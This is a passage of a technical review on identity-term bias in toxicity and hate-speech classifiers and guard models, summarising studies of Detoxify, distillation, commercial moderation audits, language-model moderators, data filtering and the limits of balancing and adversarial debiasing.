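Venkit, Srinath and Wilson (2023), in *Automated Ableism*, ran both Detoxify models on the same sentences about disability. They replaced the word "disability" or "disabled" in Reddit and Twitter posts with other terms. They also put the terms into ten templates, such as "I have a [term] friend", some with an added emotional word. The table gives the average toxicity score for the posts and, for the templates, the average rise in score compared with the same sentences without any term. Each cell gives the figure for "original" first, then the figure for "unbiased".

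| Terms inserted | Score, real posts | Rise in score, templates |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday disability terms ("autistic", "deaf", "blind", "physically handicapped", "mentally handicapped") | 0.48 → 0.25 | 0.06 → 0.10 |
| Clinical terms, such as "hearing loss" | 0.10 → 0.07 | 0.01 → 0.01 |
| Terms for people without disabilities | 0.08 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.01 |
| Common adjectives, such as "good" | 0.07 → 0.04 | 0.00 → 0.00 |

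The two tests gave opposite results. On real posts, "unbiased" gave the everyday terms about half the score that "original" did, although this was still four times its score for people without disabilities. On templates, the same terms raised the score from "unbiased" more than the score from "original".

Neither result shows whether the bias treatment worked. The two models differ in language model, training data and loss, and any of these could explain the differences in their results. The researchers did not label the altered posts for toxicity, and some readers may find "mentally handicapped" offensive in itself, so a higher score is not always a mistake. An average of 0.25 could come from a quarter of the posts scoring near 1 and the rest near 0, or from every post scoring 0.25, and these would produce very different numbers of false alarms.

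The test is also hard for "unbiased" because psychiatric or mental illness is the only disability among its nine identity labels, so the identity loss did not cover deaf or blind people.

A sound comparison would need a second version of the "unbiased" RoBERTa model, trained on the same comments but without the identity loss or the extra weight. Unitary has not released one, and no one appears to have published a test of Detoxify that uses one. The name "unbiased" therefore describes the aim of the training rather than a measured result.

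### Looking inside the "unbiased" model

Nejadgholi, Balkır and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Procedural Fairness*, studied how "unbiased" arrives at its scores, asking whether it treats praise and criticism the same way when the sentence names a particular group. They used concept activation vectors, which represent an idea as a direction inside the model.

A model like RoBERTa turns each text into a long list of numbers before it calculates a score. Texts with similar content get similar lists. The method uses these lists in four steps:

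1. Write many sentences that express one idea, such as "Gay people are [very positive adjective]", with 100 different adjectives.
2. Average the model's lists for 50 of these sentences. The result is the concept activation vector, v.
3. Take 1,000 random tweets and calculate, for each one, whether a tiny step from its own list in the direction of v would raise the toxicity score.
4. Record the share of tweets for which it would, then repeat with other random selections of 50 sentences and average the results.

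In symbols, if r is the list for a tweet and h(r) is the model's raw toxicity output,

Sensitivity = share of tweets for which ∇h(r) · v > 0

where ∇h(r) gives the direction in which the output rises fastest. A sensitivity of 1 means that adding a little of the idea raises the toxicity of every tweet, and 0 means that it raises none.

The researchers first checked the method on sentences that name no group. Sensitivity for "They are [adjective]" was 0.87 with very negative adjectives, 0.47 with negative ones and 0 with the rest. It was also 0 for a vector made from random tweets. So the model had learned to associate harsh descriptions of people, but not kind ones, with toxicity. The pattern changed when the subject was one of the seven groups from HateCheck.

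| Subject | Very negative | Negative | Neutral | Positive | Very positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| These people | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Women | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0 | 0 |
| Trans people | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0 | 0 |
| Immigrants | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0 | 0 |
| Muslims | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Black people | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Gay people | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
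| Disabled people | 0.41 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For gay people, Black people and Muslims, even very positive descriptions raised the toxicity score in most tweets. For trans people and immigrants, neutral descriptions did so but very positive ones did not. By contrast, negative descriptions of disabled people had almost no effect on the score, which suggests that the model could miss abuse.

"Unbiased" also scores different kinds of toxicity separately. Very positive descriptions of gay people, Black people and Muslims raised the identity attack score in at least 97% of tweets. Every kind of description of gay people, including praise, tended to raise the score for sexually explicit content. Nejadgholi and colleagues write that praise of Black people would raise the insult score too, but their sensitivity figures, 0.14 for positive adjectives and 0 for very positive ones, do not support this.

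The three groups with the worst results are all among the nine that Unitary's identity loss covers. Women are also among the nine, and praise of women had no effect. The identity loss therefore did not fail for every labelled group, but the model still associated some of them with toxicity after training designed to prevent it. The model had learned to use the tone of a sentence, but for these groups the name had more influence.

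Sensitivity measures how often the score would rise, not by how much. A value of 0.93 could come from hundreds of increases too small to change any decision. Nejadgholi and colleagues measure the size of the effect only for sentences of the form "They are [adjective]", not for individual groups. Appending a very negative sentence of this form to a tweet raised its toxicity score by 0.22 on average. So the experiment does not show that the model would flag "Gay people are wonderful". It also uses a single sentence structure and does not include the "original" model, which may have been worse.

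The weak response to "disabled people" seems to contradict Venkit and colleagues' finding that disability terms raised the same model's scores. But they inserted words such as "deaf" and "mentally handicapped", which the model may score differently from "disabled people". A developer who tests one term for a group can't assume that the result holds for that term's synonyms.

Nejadgholi and colleagues suggest adding praise of gay people, Black people and Muslims to the training data, along with very negative statements about disabled people. They did not retrain the model to test this.

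### Compressing a model

Large classifiers are expensive to run on millions of comments, so developers often train a small one to imitate them. In this process, called distillation, the large model (the teacher) scores many unlabelled comments, and the small model (the student) learns to reproduce those scores. *Lost in Distillation* (Chvasta, Lees and colleagues, 2022) examines how distillation affected identity-term bias in Jigsaw's models, which the company had wanted to improve without raising their running costs.

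Their main teacher was a version of BERT with 235 million parameters, trained partly on 2 million examples added to reduce bias. The student had 23 million parameters and was trained on 28 million comments scored by the teacher, the teacher's own labelled data, and 1.7 million bias-reducing examples. The researchers also repeated the experiment with smaller models trained only on public data, without any bias treatment, including a small model trained on Civil Comments without a teacher. Each figure below is an AUC, and the arrows run from teacher to student.

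| Test | Jigsaw's data | Public data | Small model without a teacher, public data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | 0.969 → 0.974 | 0.981 → 0.970 | 0.965 |
| Template sentences | 0.994 → 0.993 | 0.997 → 0.955 | 0.961 |
| Template sentences with filler text | 0.996 → 0.949 | 0.983 → 0.916 | 0.923 |
| HateCheck | 0.831 → 0.664 | 0.701 → 0.575 | 0.560 |
| Swapped identity terms | 0.954 → 0.854 | 0.892 → 0.754 | 0.774 |

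Jigsaw's student looks as good as its teacher on the first two tests but does much worse on the other three. The first two alone would suggest that the smaller model had kept both the accuracy and the bias treatment. On Civil Comments, the student also had a lower BPSN AUC than the teacher in every identity group, which points to more false alarms.

The filler text is especially informative because it does not change whether a sentence is toxic. The student detects patterns of two to six consecutive words or word fragments and keeps the strongest signal for each pattern, wherever it occurs. It can learn that a short template phrase is harmless, but it has no good way to connect an identity term with words further away. The teacher can make such connections, and the filler did not lower its AUC. The student's limitation would also help explain why balancing data can do more for short comments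 than for long ones, at least in small models.

The sentences with swapped terms show errors in both directions. The student scored the harmless "I do not know many blacks" at 0.610, up from the teacher's 0.162, and the abusive "Never trust a single word said by a black" at 0.347, down from 0.794. At a threshold of 0.5, the student misclassifies both sentences, which the teacher classified correctly. The researchers picked examples with large differences, so most sentences will have changed less. They suspect that the student relies more on individual words than the teacher does.

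The small model's bias probably comes mainly from its limited design rather than from distillation. The last column of the table shows that the small model trained without a teacher did about as badly as the distilled one on every identity test. Distillation raised the small model's AUC on ordinary comments from 0.965 to 0.970 but did not give it the teacher's ability to use context. Gains from training on more teacher-scored comments levelled off after about 10 million.

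Detoxify users face a similar choice between the full "unbiased" model and a smaller version, which had a contest score of 93.36 compared with 93.64 for the full model at the time. Unitary built the smaller version from a compact language model and does not describe it as distilled. The small drop in contest score is weak evidence that the smaller version handles identity terms as well as the full model, since Jigsaw's student model lost 0.1 in AUC on swapped identity terms while improving on ordinary comments.

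## Audits of classifiers in use, including language models

Websites usually get their toxicity classifier from another company. They can send it text and read the scores, but they can't inspect its training data or run a copy without the bias treatment. Outside auditors face the same limits, so they can measure how often a service flags harmless comments about a group at the time of the test, but they can't tell whether it used to do worse or what retraining changed. Their results go out of date whenever the company replaces the model, and nobody will be able to repeat the tests of Perspective once it closes at the end of 2026.

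### Five commercial services

For their 2025 audit, Hartmann and colleagues sent about five million queries to Perspective and to moderation services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. They ran the main tests twice in 2024, a few months apart, with consistent results. The texts came from four data sets: Civil Comments; HateXplain, a set of short posts with explicit hate speech; ToxiGen, which consists largely of machine-written sentences with implicit prejudice; and the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC), which focuses on implied stereotypes. In each cell below, the first figure is the share of non-hateful texts that the service flagged, and the second is the share of hateful texts it missed.

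| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | ToxiGen | SBIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% / 8.1% | 44.2% / 20.0% | 7.2% / 51.9% | 12.9% / 25.1% |
| Google | 58.4% / 1.8% | 76.8% / 4.0% | 39.1% / 35.5% | 50.3% / 22.4% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% / 28.1% | 61.2% / 10.3% | 16.4% / 63.9% | 32.0% / 42.0% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% / 25.6% | 41.1% / 8.9% | 5.6% / 33.2% | 9.0% / 53.4% |
| Perspective | 3.3% / 20.9% | 42.3% / 20.6% | 1.2% / 75.4% | 21.8% / 55.0% |

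Google's service had the most false alarms on every data set. Perspective had the fewest on Civil Comments and ToxiGen, but it missed three quarters of the hateful ToxiGen sentences, so its low rate there mostly means that it flagged very little. (OpenAI's 33.2% on ToxiGen does not fit its published accuracy of 70.3%, which would imply about 54%.)

All five services flagged more than 40% of the non-hateful HateXplain posts, partly because the dataset's labels mark hate speech, while the services also detect insults and profanity. A post that insults one person can be toxic without being hateful, and words such as "coward", "loser" and "bitch" contributed heavily to the supposed errors.

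Google had the most extreme result for particular groups, flagging up to 99% of the harmless ToxiGen sentences about Jewish people and disabled people. It labelled 385 of 400 sentences about Jewish people as toxic, although only 200 were. Overall, the services tended to over-flag text about Black and LGBTQIA+ people.

Most of the published group results are pinned AUCs, which do not separate false alarms from missed abuse. The ranking of groups by pinned AUC also varies between datasets. On Civil Comments, Amazon's, OpenAI's and Perspective's services all had their lowest pinned AUC on comments about LGBTQIA+ people, at 85%, 72% and 86%. On HateXplain, the pinned AUC for the same group was at or near the highest for all three. A site can't assume that the group on which a service performs worst in an audit will also be the one on which it performs worst among the site's own users.

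### Swapping the identity term

To test the effect of the word itself, Hartmann and colleagues compiled 34 pairs of terms, such as "gay" and "straight" or "Muslim" and "Christian". They swapped the terms in 25,738 of the template sentences from Dixon and colleagues and in 9,190 HateXplain posts, then compared the scores. Averaged over the services, "Being Muslim is fun" scored 0.42 and "Being Christian is fun" scored 0.36.

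The differences were larger in harmless text than in hateful text, where other words had already raised the score. Terms for LGBTQIA+ people raised scores the most in every service and both sets of sentences. The average difference was 0.24 for "gay" but only 0.05 for "LGBTQ+", so an average over several terms for a group can hide the word that causes most of the bias. OpenAI's service showed the least bias overall. Amazon's gave noticeably higher scores to harmless sentences about Muslims and Jews. Terms for women and Black people had smaller effects, and terms for Latino people often lowered the score, though some of those swaps replaced "latino" with "white man", which changes more than ethnicity.

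Google's service over-flagged a lot of text but showed no large difference between "Muslim" and "Christian". Hartmann and colleagues suggest that it may be reacting to related words such as "Islam". Or it may react to religious terms of all kinds. "Christians", "Mormon" and "Hindu" were among the words that contributed most to its false alarms, and swapping one religion for another can't reveal a bias against both.

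### Which words caused the errors

The researchers found these words with Shapley values. The method hides different combinations of words in a sentence, records how the score changes, and averages each word's contribution over the combinations. Because this takes many queries, they calculated the values only for misclassified texts. Two of the researchers then used the values as a guide to sort a sample of 928 false alarms by type.

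Neutral mentions of a group accounted for 27% of Microsoft's false alarms in the sample, 20% of Amazon's, 18% of Google's and 15% of OpenAI's, but only 6% of Perspective's. Slurs used without hate accounted for 23% of Perspective's false alarms. In another 13%, the researchers thought the text was hateful and the data set's label was wrong.

Jigsaw had trained Perspective with extra harmless mentions of identity groups, and a low share of errors on neutral mentions is consistent with that training having worked. But the audit didn't compare Perspective with a version trained without them, and these percentages are shares of each service's errors, not error rates. A service that makes many errors on neutral mentions can still have a low share of them if it makes far more errors on slurs.

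### A second audit with the opposite ranking

In *Watching the AI Watchdogs*, Achara and Chhabra (2025) tested OpenAI, Perspective, Google and Clarifai on labelled Jigsaw comments that mention a single identity. All four services showed the largest differences between groups in comments about sexual orientation, which agrees with the swap tests. But Achara and Chhabra ranked Google's service fairest and OpenAI's least fair, almost the reverse of what Hartmann and colleagues found.

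The choice of measure probably explains much of this. Achara and Chhabra compared the share of comments flagged for each group, whether or not the comments were toxic. A service that flags most comments about every group will have similar rates for all of them, and Google's service flagged more than the others did. Toxicity rates also differ between groups in Civil Comments, so a classifier that made no mistakes would still flag the groups at different rates and be penalised on this measure.

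Achara and Chhabra also compared flag rates among comments with a similar attitude towards the group, as judged by another language model. This removes some of the difference in content, but a comment can be negative about a group without being toxic. They used a threshold of 0.5 and found that a threshold of 0.7 made some results fairer and others less fair. The two audits also list different versions of OpenAI's model, so some of their disagreement about it may come from changes to the model.

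### Four language models on identical sentences

Newer systems often use a general language model instead of a dedicated classifier to detect hateful text. Wang and Song tested four inexpensive ones in September 2026: DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash. They gave each model all 3,728 HateCheck cases and asked for a label, a confidence score and a short reason. Balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on hateful and non-hateful cases, was between 0.953 and 0.966.

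This implies a low rate of false alarms. Even if the weakest model had made no mistakes on the hateful cases, it must have judged at least 90.6% of the non-hateful ones correctly to average 0.953. Perspective judged 48.2% of the non-hateful cases in the same suite correctly in the winter of 2020–21.

GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of the non-hateful cases about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. However, eight of its 13 false alarms about Black people were on reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes only for some groups. Wang and Song therefore compared the groups on the 421 templates that exist for all seven, 96 of them non-hateful. GLM's excess error for Black people fell to 3.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 7.8), or three or four additional false alarms. Most of the other differences in false alarms largely disappeared.

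The difference in missed hate persisted. On the 325 hateful templates, Hy4 missed statements about women 8.3 points more often than the same statements about the other groups, and DeepSeek missed them 4.4 points more often. The gap was 1.6 points for GLM and negligible for MiniMax. Hy4 also missed hate against immigrants 2.9 points more often.

The reasons the models gave suggest how this happens. Hy4 described "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike of one individual, but called the same sentence about trans people an attack on a group. Using automatic text patterns, Wang and Song found this kind of contrast in 22 of the 30 templates in which Hy4 missed the version about women but correctly labelled versions about other groups. A model's stated reason may not have determined its answer, but moderators who rely on these reasons would still see two standards applied to the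 same sentence.

They then added HateCheck's definition of hate speech, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, to the prompt. The gap for women fell from 8.3 to 6.7 points in Hy4 and from 4.4 to 2.6 in DeepSeek. Neither change was statistically significant, so the definition may have helped a little but clearly did not solve the problem. It also widened Hy4's gap for immigrants, whom it does not mention, from 2.9 to 6.7 points. In several cases, the reason given in Hy4's output was that immigrants were not on the list of protected characteristics.

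Some remaining false alarms do not depend on the group. MiniMax wrongly flagged 27 of 173 statements that quote or mention hate to oppose it. All four models made the same mistake on 26 cases, but 24 of these were abuse of individuals or of unprotected groups, such as "You are human garbage", which a toxicity classifier should flag. A model's reported confidence would not reliably reveal its errors, since MiniMax reported a confidence of at least 0.9 for 84% of its mistakes.

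These results are good evidence that false alarms on short, friendly or neutral sentences containing identity terms have become much rarer. They are weaker evidence about how the models would perform in moderation. HateCheck has been public for years, so its sentences may have been in the models' training data. Its cases are also short, and the classifiers tested earlier were much less reliable on long or unfamiliar text than on templates. The improvement can't be attributed to context-sensitive training, because the models also differ from older classifiers in size, design and general training, and Wang and Song could not compare any model with and without a bias treatment. It may come from models that are better at interpreting sentences.

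### Guard models on web text

A guard model is a language model trained to check users' requests to another model and that model's answers. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) tested three guard models and four training-data filters on sentences from Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. The table shows the share of sentences flagged by two of the guard models and by a blocklist of sexual words that developers have used to filter training data. The third guard model, Llama Guard 3, showed the same pattern.

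| System | Cisgender people | Transgender people | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% |
| Sexual-word blocklist | 48.5% | 76.8% | 47.3% | 61.4% |

These rates are far higher than the guard models would produce on ordinary web text, because every sentence in this comparison had triggered at least one of the four filters. Of the 257,210 sentences on the same pages that triggered none of the filters, each guard model flagged between 1.5% and 4.2%. The researchers also counted Qwen3Guard's middle label, "controversial", as unsafe.

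These flag rates are not false positive rates, because people had not labelled most of the sentences. The blocklist only matches words, yet it flagged mentions of transgender people about 1.6 times as often as mentions of cisgender people, a difference as large as the guard models'. The sentences about transgender people therefore probably contained more sexual vocabulary, some of which may be words for transgender people themselves. The guard models could be flagging that vocabulary rather than the identity. Qwen3Guard also flagged 98.7% of mentions of Central Americans, and the blocklist flagged 99.3%. An unusual batch of web pages seems a more likely explanation than an almost total bias.

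Two linguistics students then read 500 of the sentences and decided whether to remove each one. They would have kept 91.3% of what the guard models flagged and 88.5% of what the filters flagged. One sentence they would have kept describes a Black woman singing about sex in the early 1970s. These results support the view that the systems remove far too much, although the sample was chosen to include many cases on which filters and guard models disagreed, and the students agreed with each other only moderately (0.46, where 1 is perfect). Stranisci and colleagues do not report the students' decisions separately for each group, so it is unclear how much of the difference in the table consists of false alarms.

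A multilingual test gives another reason not to judge guard models by false alarms alone. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) tested five open systems, including two guard models, in eleven languages, using harmful statements paired with similar-looking harmless ones. The systems did worse than individual native speakers in 51 of 55 combinations of system and language. The more capable systems did better in nine of the languages but stayed close to chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in the Latin alphabet.

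A system that can't process a language may give most texts in that language low toxicity scores. A report that lists only false alarms will then make the language the system handles worst look like the one it treats most fairly. The same can happen with identity groups. The test compares languages and does not measure bias against particular identity terms.

### Harmless queer slang

Labelled examples of real speech avoid some of the problems with web text. *SLAyiNG* (2025) provides 3,405 sentences containing queer slang, collected from Reddit, podcasts and film and television subtitles. Its creators kept only sentences that they judged harmless, so any that a classifier flags count as false alarms. They tested two classifiers at a threshold of 0.5:

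- The filter for Dolma, a public collection of training text for language models, flagged 7.81%, or about 270 sentences.
- A version of HateBERT trained on ToxiGen flagged 31.16%, or about 1,060 sentences.

The Dolma filter is a simple word-based classifier trained on Jigsaw's labelled comments. The other model was designed to detect implicit hate, which may make it more likely to flag any sentence about a minority.

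Reclaimed slurs received the highest scores, but some other terms scored just as high, including "throw shade" (to insult someone subtly) and "drag family", which come from drag culture and have roots in Black and Latino communities. "Cunty", a compliment in this slang, also scored high, probably because the classifiers associated it with the ordinary insult.

The labels depend heavily on one main annotator. Volunteers from the community checked about 12% of the sentences and agreed fairly well with that annotator on whether a sentence was harmful (0.66 out of 1). The test's main weakness is that it has no comparison group of similar sentences containing other kinds of slang, so it can't show how much of the 31% is bias against queer speech and how much is a tendency to flag informal language. It also doesn't show how often these filters flag a plain statement such as "I am gay".

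### Effects on language models

False alarms in a training filter can change what a language model learns. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* measured this with a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on C4, a large collection of web pages. The researchers trained more copies after removing every page that Perspective scored above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05, which left 85%, 57% and 22% of the pages.

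They measured how well each copy predicted new text about different groups. The measure is the loss per token (a word or part of a word), which is lower when the model gives the actual next token a higher probability:

Loss = −average of log P(next token)

The standard model predicted Wikipedia sentences about female and male actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412. Filtering raised the loss for both, but more for female actors. It also raised the loss more for text about ethnic minorities than for text about European Americans. The largest increase was for text about Hispanic Americans, which the standard model had predicted best. Tweets in African American English were already harder to predict than tweets in white-aligned English, and filtering widened that gap too.

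Jigsaw had already added harmless identity mentions to Perspective's training data by then, but they did not prevent the damage. The experiment can't show whether a classifier trained without them would have done more. The strictest filter also left the model with much less text, but that doesn't obviously explain why some groups lost more than others.

Human ratings showed that Perspective exaggerated some of the remaining toxicity. The researchers prompted the most strictly filtered model with tweets in each dialect and had it continue them. By Perspective's scores, the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts was 22% for African American English and 14% for white-aligned English. When people rated 100 continuations for each dialect, average toxicity was 0.02 for African American English and 0.04 for white-aligned English, a difference well within the margin of error. A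 developer who trusted the automatic scores might have filtered more African American English to correct a difference that human raters did not find.

Classifiers can also steer a language model that has already been trained. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) tested four ways of making the language model GPT-2 less toxic. All four used Civil Comments, with no reported bias mitigation. One of them, PPLM, trains a toxicity classifier on GPT-2's internal representations, then adjusts those representations as the model generates text to lower the classifier's toxicity score.

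The study measured the harm with perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. With PPLM, GPT-2's perplexity rose by a factor of 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English and by a factor of 4.3 on harmless tweets containing words such as "gay" or "Muslim". The loss rose by 0.74 and 1.46, respectively. The tweets with identity terms came from a separate search, so differences in subject or style may account for some of the gap.

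The comparison between dialects is better controlled, because each tweet in African American English had an equivalent in white-aligned English. Before treatment with another method, GeDi, the model's perplexity was about three times as high on the tweets in African American English as on their equivalents. At GeDi's strongest setting, it was almost 400 times as high. Crowd workers also found that the treated models' continuations of tweets in African American English were less fluent and more likely to change the subject.

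Xu and colleagues attribute these effects to the false association in the toxicity data. If a classifier treats "gay" as a sign of toxicity, steering away from toxicity also means steering away from the word. This explanation fits the results, but they did not test it directly by repeating the experiment with a classifier trained to avoid the association.

Loss and perplexity can also miss serious harm. Suppose a developer leaves the language model alone and only rejects some of its finished texts. If the filter accepts at least a share ε of them, the loss on a text of n tokens can rise by no more than

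Maximum increase per token = −(ln ε) ÷ n

For a text of 100 tokens and a filter that accepts as little as 1%, the limit on the increase in loss is 4.6 ÷ 100, or 0.046. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* points out that even a classifier that flagged every mention of female actors would barely change the loss, although the finished system would almost never write about them.

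## Why the association survives retraining

A classifier trained to minimise its errors will use any word that helps predict the labels, whether or not the word makes a comment toxic. Retraining can make a particular word less predictive, but the association often survives. Researchers have proposed several explanations, and some fit the results much better than others.

### How much one word can add

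In the Wikipedia comments that Dixon and colleagues used, "gay" appears in 3% of toxic comments and 0.5% of all comments. If 9.6% of comments are toxic, the word must appear in about 0.23% of the non-toxic ones. Bayes' rule turns these shares into a multiplier for the odds of toxicity, which are the probability that a comment is toxic divided by the probability that it isn't:

Odds with the word = odds from the rest of the comment × (word's share of toxic comments ÷ word's share of non-toxic comments)

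For "gay", the multiplier is about 13. If the rest of a comment suggests a 5% chance of toxicity, the odds are 0.05 ÷ 0.95, or 0.053. Multiplying by 13 raises the odds to 0.68, a probability of about 40%. Other words give very different results, although the published shares are rounded and the smaller multipliers are rough.

| Word | Share of toxic comments | Share of non-toxic comments | Multiplier | A 5% chance becomes |
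|---|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.23% | 13 | 40% |
| homosexual | 0.8% | 0.14% | 5.9 | 24% |
| muslim | 0.2% | 0.09% | 2.2 | 11% |
| black | 0.7% | 0.59% | 1.2 | 6% |

The calculation assumes that the word and the rest of the comment are independent once the label is known, so that "gay" is equally common among toxic comments whatever else they contain, and likewise among non-toxic ones. Real language doesn't fit this assumption, because the word is probably little evidence of toxicity after "I am a" but may be strong evidence after "you are so". A classifier that used context would learn a different multiplier for each kind of sentence, but the training data had only about 270 harmless comments with "gay".

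Word counts also don't explain the bias against black people, since the multiplier for "black" is close to 1. The word has uses unrelated to race, so counting it probably understates how often comments about black people are toxic. Borkan and colleagues point out that the groups facing the most bias are frequent targets of attack online.

### What balancing changes

Adding harmless comments that contain "gay" until only 9.6% of comments with the word are toxic lowers the multiplier to 1, so a 5% chance stays at 5%. Adding just half of the roughly 3,200 comments needed would lower the multiplier from 13 to 1.9, so a 5% chance would rise only to 9%. By this arithmetic, even incomplete balancing should nearly eliminate the problem, but Dixon and colleagues' balanced model kept about 70% of the original unevenness in false positives across their 51 terms.

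One reason is that a word can be balanced across a dataset but not in every context. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) illustrates this with four short reviews. "Very good" and "not bad" are favourable, while "very bad" and "not good" are unfavourable. Each word appears equally often in both classes, so no single word predicts the label. A model can still get all four right by memorising the pairs, but it will then misjudge "not very good". Similarly, "gay" can be balanced across a dataset and still be a sign of toxicity beside certain other words.

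Sen and colleagues suggest that training on nearly identical sentences with opposite labels may not prevent such shortcuts, because editing the words most central to hate or sexism can lead a model to ignore the context of those words.

Results from the Founta tweets also show that a weaker correlation between identity terms and toxic labels in the training data does not guarantee fewer false positives. Zhou and colleagues measured this correlation, where 0 means no relationship, at 0.045 in the full data, 0.008 in the hardest third and 0.077 in the easiest third. Yet the classifier trained on the easiest third had the lowest false positive rate on identity terms, partly because it flagged less abuse as well.

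### Untreated words and longer comments

Developers have mostly corrected for bias in short texts and for words on a list. If bias survives because of this limited coverage, it should shrink for the listed words in texts of similar length and persist elsewhere. Results from the two versions of Perspective fit this prediction well, since the gains came mainly on short comments and were absent for some groups that had no added training text.

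However, limited coverage cannot explain the bias that remains for terms that were treated. "Gay" was on the list and the template sentences were short, but the later version still scored harmless sentences with "gay" as more toxic than almost all other harmless sentences. A longer list would also be of limited use for words with many meanings. Dixon and colleagues name "white" and "black" as words that need a method less dependent on individual terms.

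### Harmless text from a different source

Dixon and colleagues added encyclopedia articles to a collection of comments. A classifier that can distinguish the two styles could learn that "gay" is harmless in an article and still treat it as a sign of toxicity in an argument. The multiplier would be 1 in the combined data but 13 among the comments.

Two results suggest that this is at most part of the problem. The added articles reduced bias on template sentences, which don't resemble encyclopedia text. When Zhang and colleagues balanced Civil Comments with comments from Wikipedia, another outside source, the unevenness in false positives fell by 94%. A direct test would instead add the same number of harmless comments from the original site, but these are rare and costly to label.

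The source of the text affects how often a classifier raises false alarms. In *Features or Spurious Artifacts?*, Ramponi and Tonelli (2022) trained BERT to detect hate speech in the Founta tweets. The model wrongly flagged 11% of the non-hateful tweets that contained common identity terms, but 42% of such posts on Gab and 40% on Stormfront. Unfamiliar style may not be the only reason for the difference, because harmless posts on those two sites may also be harder to judge.

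### Other words with the same signal

Panda and colleagues found that hiding only the identity terms changed little, while also hiding the words associated with them helped. Both results fit the idea that words that often accompany "gay" carry the same signal. But when Steed and colleagues removed only identity terms from the training data of a network with no earlier training on general text, the old pattern disappeared. Associated words are therefore not always enough to preserve it, and in models such as RoBERTa the earlier training probably contributes.

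Removing one misleading cue can also increase a model's dependence on others. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, prove that this can happen in a simple linear model. They also found that a classifier detecting lipstick in photographs of celebrities became more sensitive to earrings when they removed hair colour as a cue.

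### Four kinds of predictive word

Ramponi and Tonelli argue that developers should not treat all predictive words alike. They measured how strongly each word, or part of a word, was associated with hate speech on Reddit, Twitter, Gab and Stormfront, and averaged the results. Two annotators then sorted the 200 most predictive into four kinds. Their agreement was 0.69 before they discussed their differences and 0.83 afterwards, where 1 is perfect agreement.

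| | Related to an identity | Not related to an identity |
|---|---|---|
| Authentic: likely to help detect hate on other sites | Slurs, including reclaimed ones | "kill", "idiots", swear words |
| Spurious: not expected to indicate hate | "muslim", "woman", "LGBT" | "people", "Trump", "RT" (a repost on Twitter) |

One treatment deleted the spurious words from the training text, and the other replaced them all with a single artificial word that never appears in the test data. The table gives false positive rates, averaged over three runs, on posts that contain spurious identity terms. Each classifier was trained and tested on the same platform.

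| Platform | Ordinary BERT | Identity terms deleted | Identity terms replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 11.3% | 9.5% | 7.5% |
| Twitter | 11.0% | 7.0% | 5.4% |
| Gab | 31.4% | 21.5% | 13.6% |
| Stormfront | 15.7% | 15.3% | 9.9% |

Replacement worked better than deletion on every platform. Ramponi and Tonelli suggest that deletion shifts the signal to neighbouring words, while with replacement the artificial word absorbs it. Overall F1 rose slightly on Reddit and fell by about two points on the other three platforms. Deleting or replacing the spurious words unrelated to identity had no consistent effect on false alarms.

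These results seem to conflict with those of Panda and colleagues, who got almost no benefit from hiding identity terms alone. The choice of words may explain the difference, because Ramponi and Tonelli took theirs from the strongest predictors in the data instead of a general list. Ramponi and Tonelli do not report how much hate the treated models missed in posts with identity terms, so some of the improvement may come from flagging fewer posts overall.

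### Traces left after adversarial training

Schäfer and colleagues used adversarial training, which changes the encoder so that a small classifier, the adversary, fails to predict the group from the encoder's output. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018) tested whether the adversary's failure means that the information is gone.

The researchers trained encoders to predict either the sentiment of a tweet or whether it mentioned another user. They tried to remove information about the tweet author's race (inferred from dialect and location), gender and age, with two equally large groups for each. After training, they froze the encoder and trained a new classifier, with the same design as the adversary, to predict the attribute from the encoder's output. An accuracy of 50% would mean the new classifier did no better than chance.

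| Task and attribute | Recovered after ordinary training | Recovered after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention of a user, race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention of a user, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention of a user, age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

The adversaries' accuracy was about 50% in every case, but the new classifiers did better. Between about 40% and 85% of the original leakage remained, measured as accuracy above 50%. Race was easier to recover from tweets that the encoder had not seen in training, with 59.7% accuracy. Using five adversaries at once lowered the 56.0% to 54.8%, but with ten the encoder could not learn the main task.

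Rare words may be part of the reason. Tweets for which the new classifiers consistently predicted the correct race label contained rarer words than tweets on which the classifiers disagreed. Because a rare word seldom appears in training, the encoder has little chance to lose the word's association with a group.

Elazar and Goldberg studied the demographic traits of writers, not the groups a comment mentions, and did not test toxicity. Their result still means that a toxicity classifier can retain information about identity even when its adversary can no longer detect it. A classifier can retain this information without being biased, and a hate speech classifier needs to recognise when a sentence names a group.

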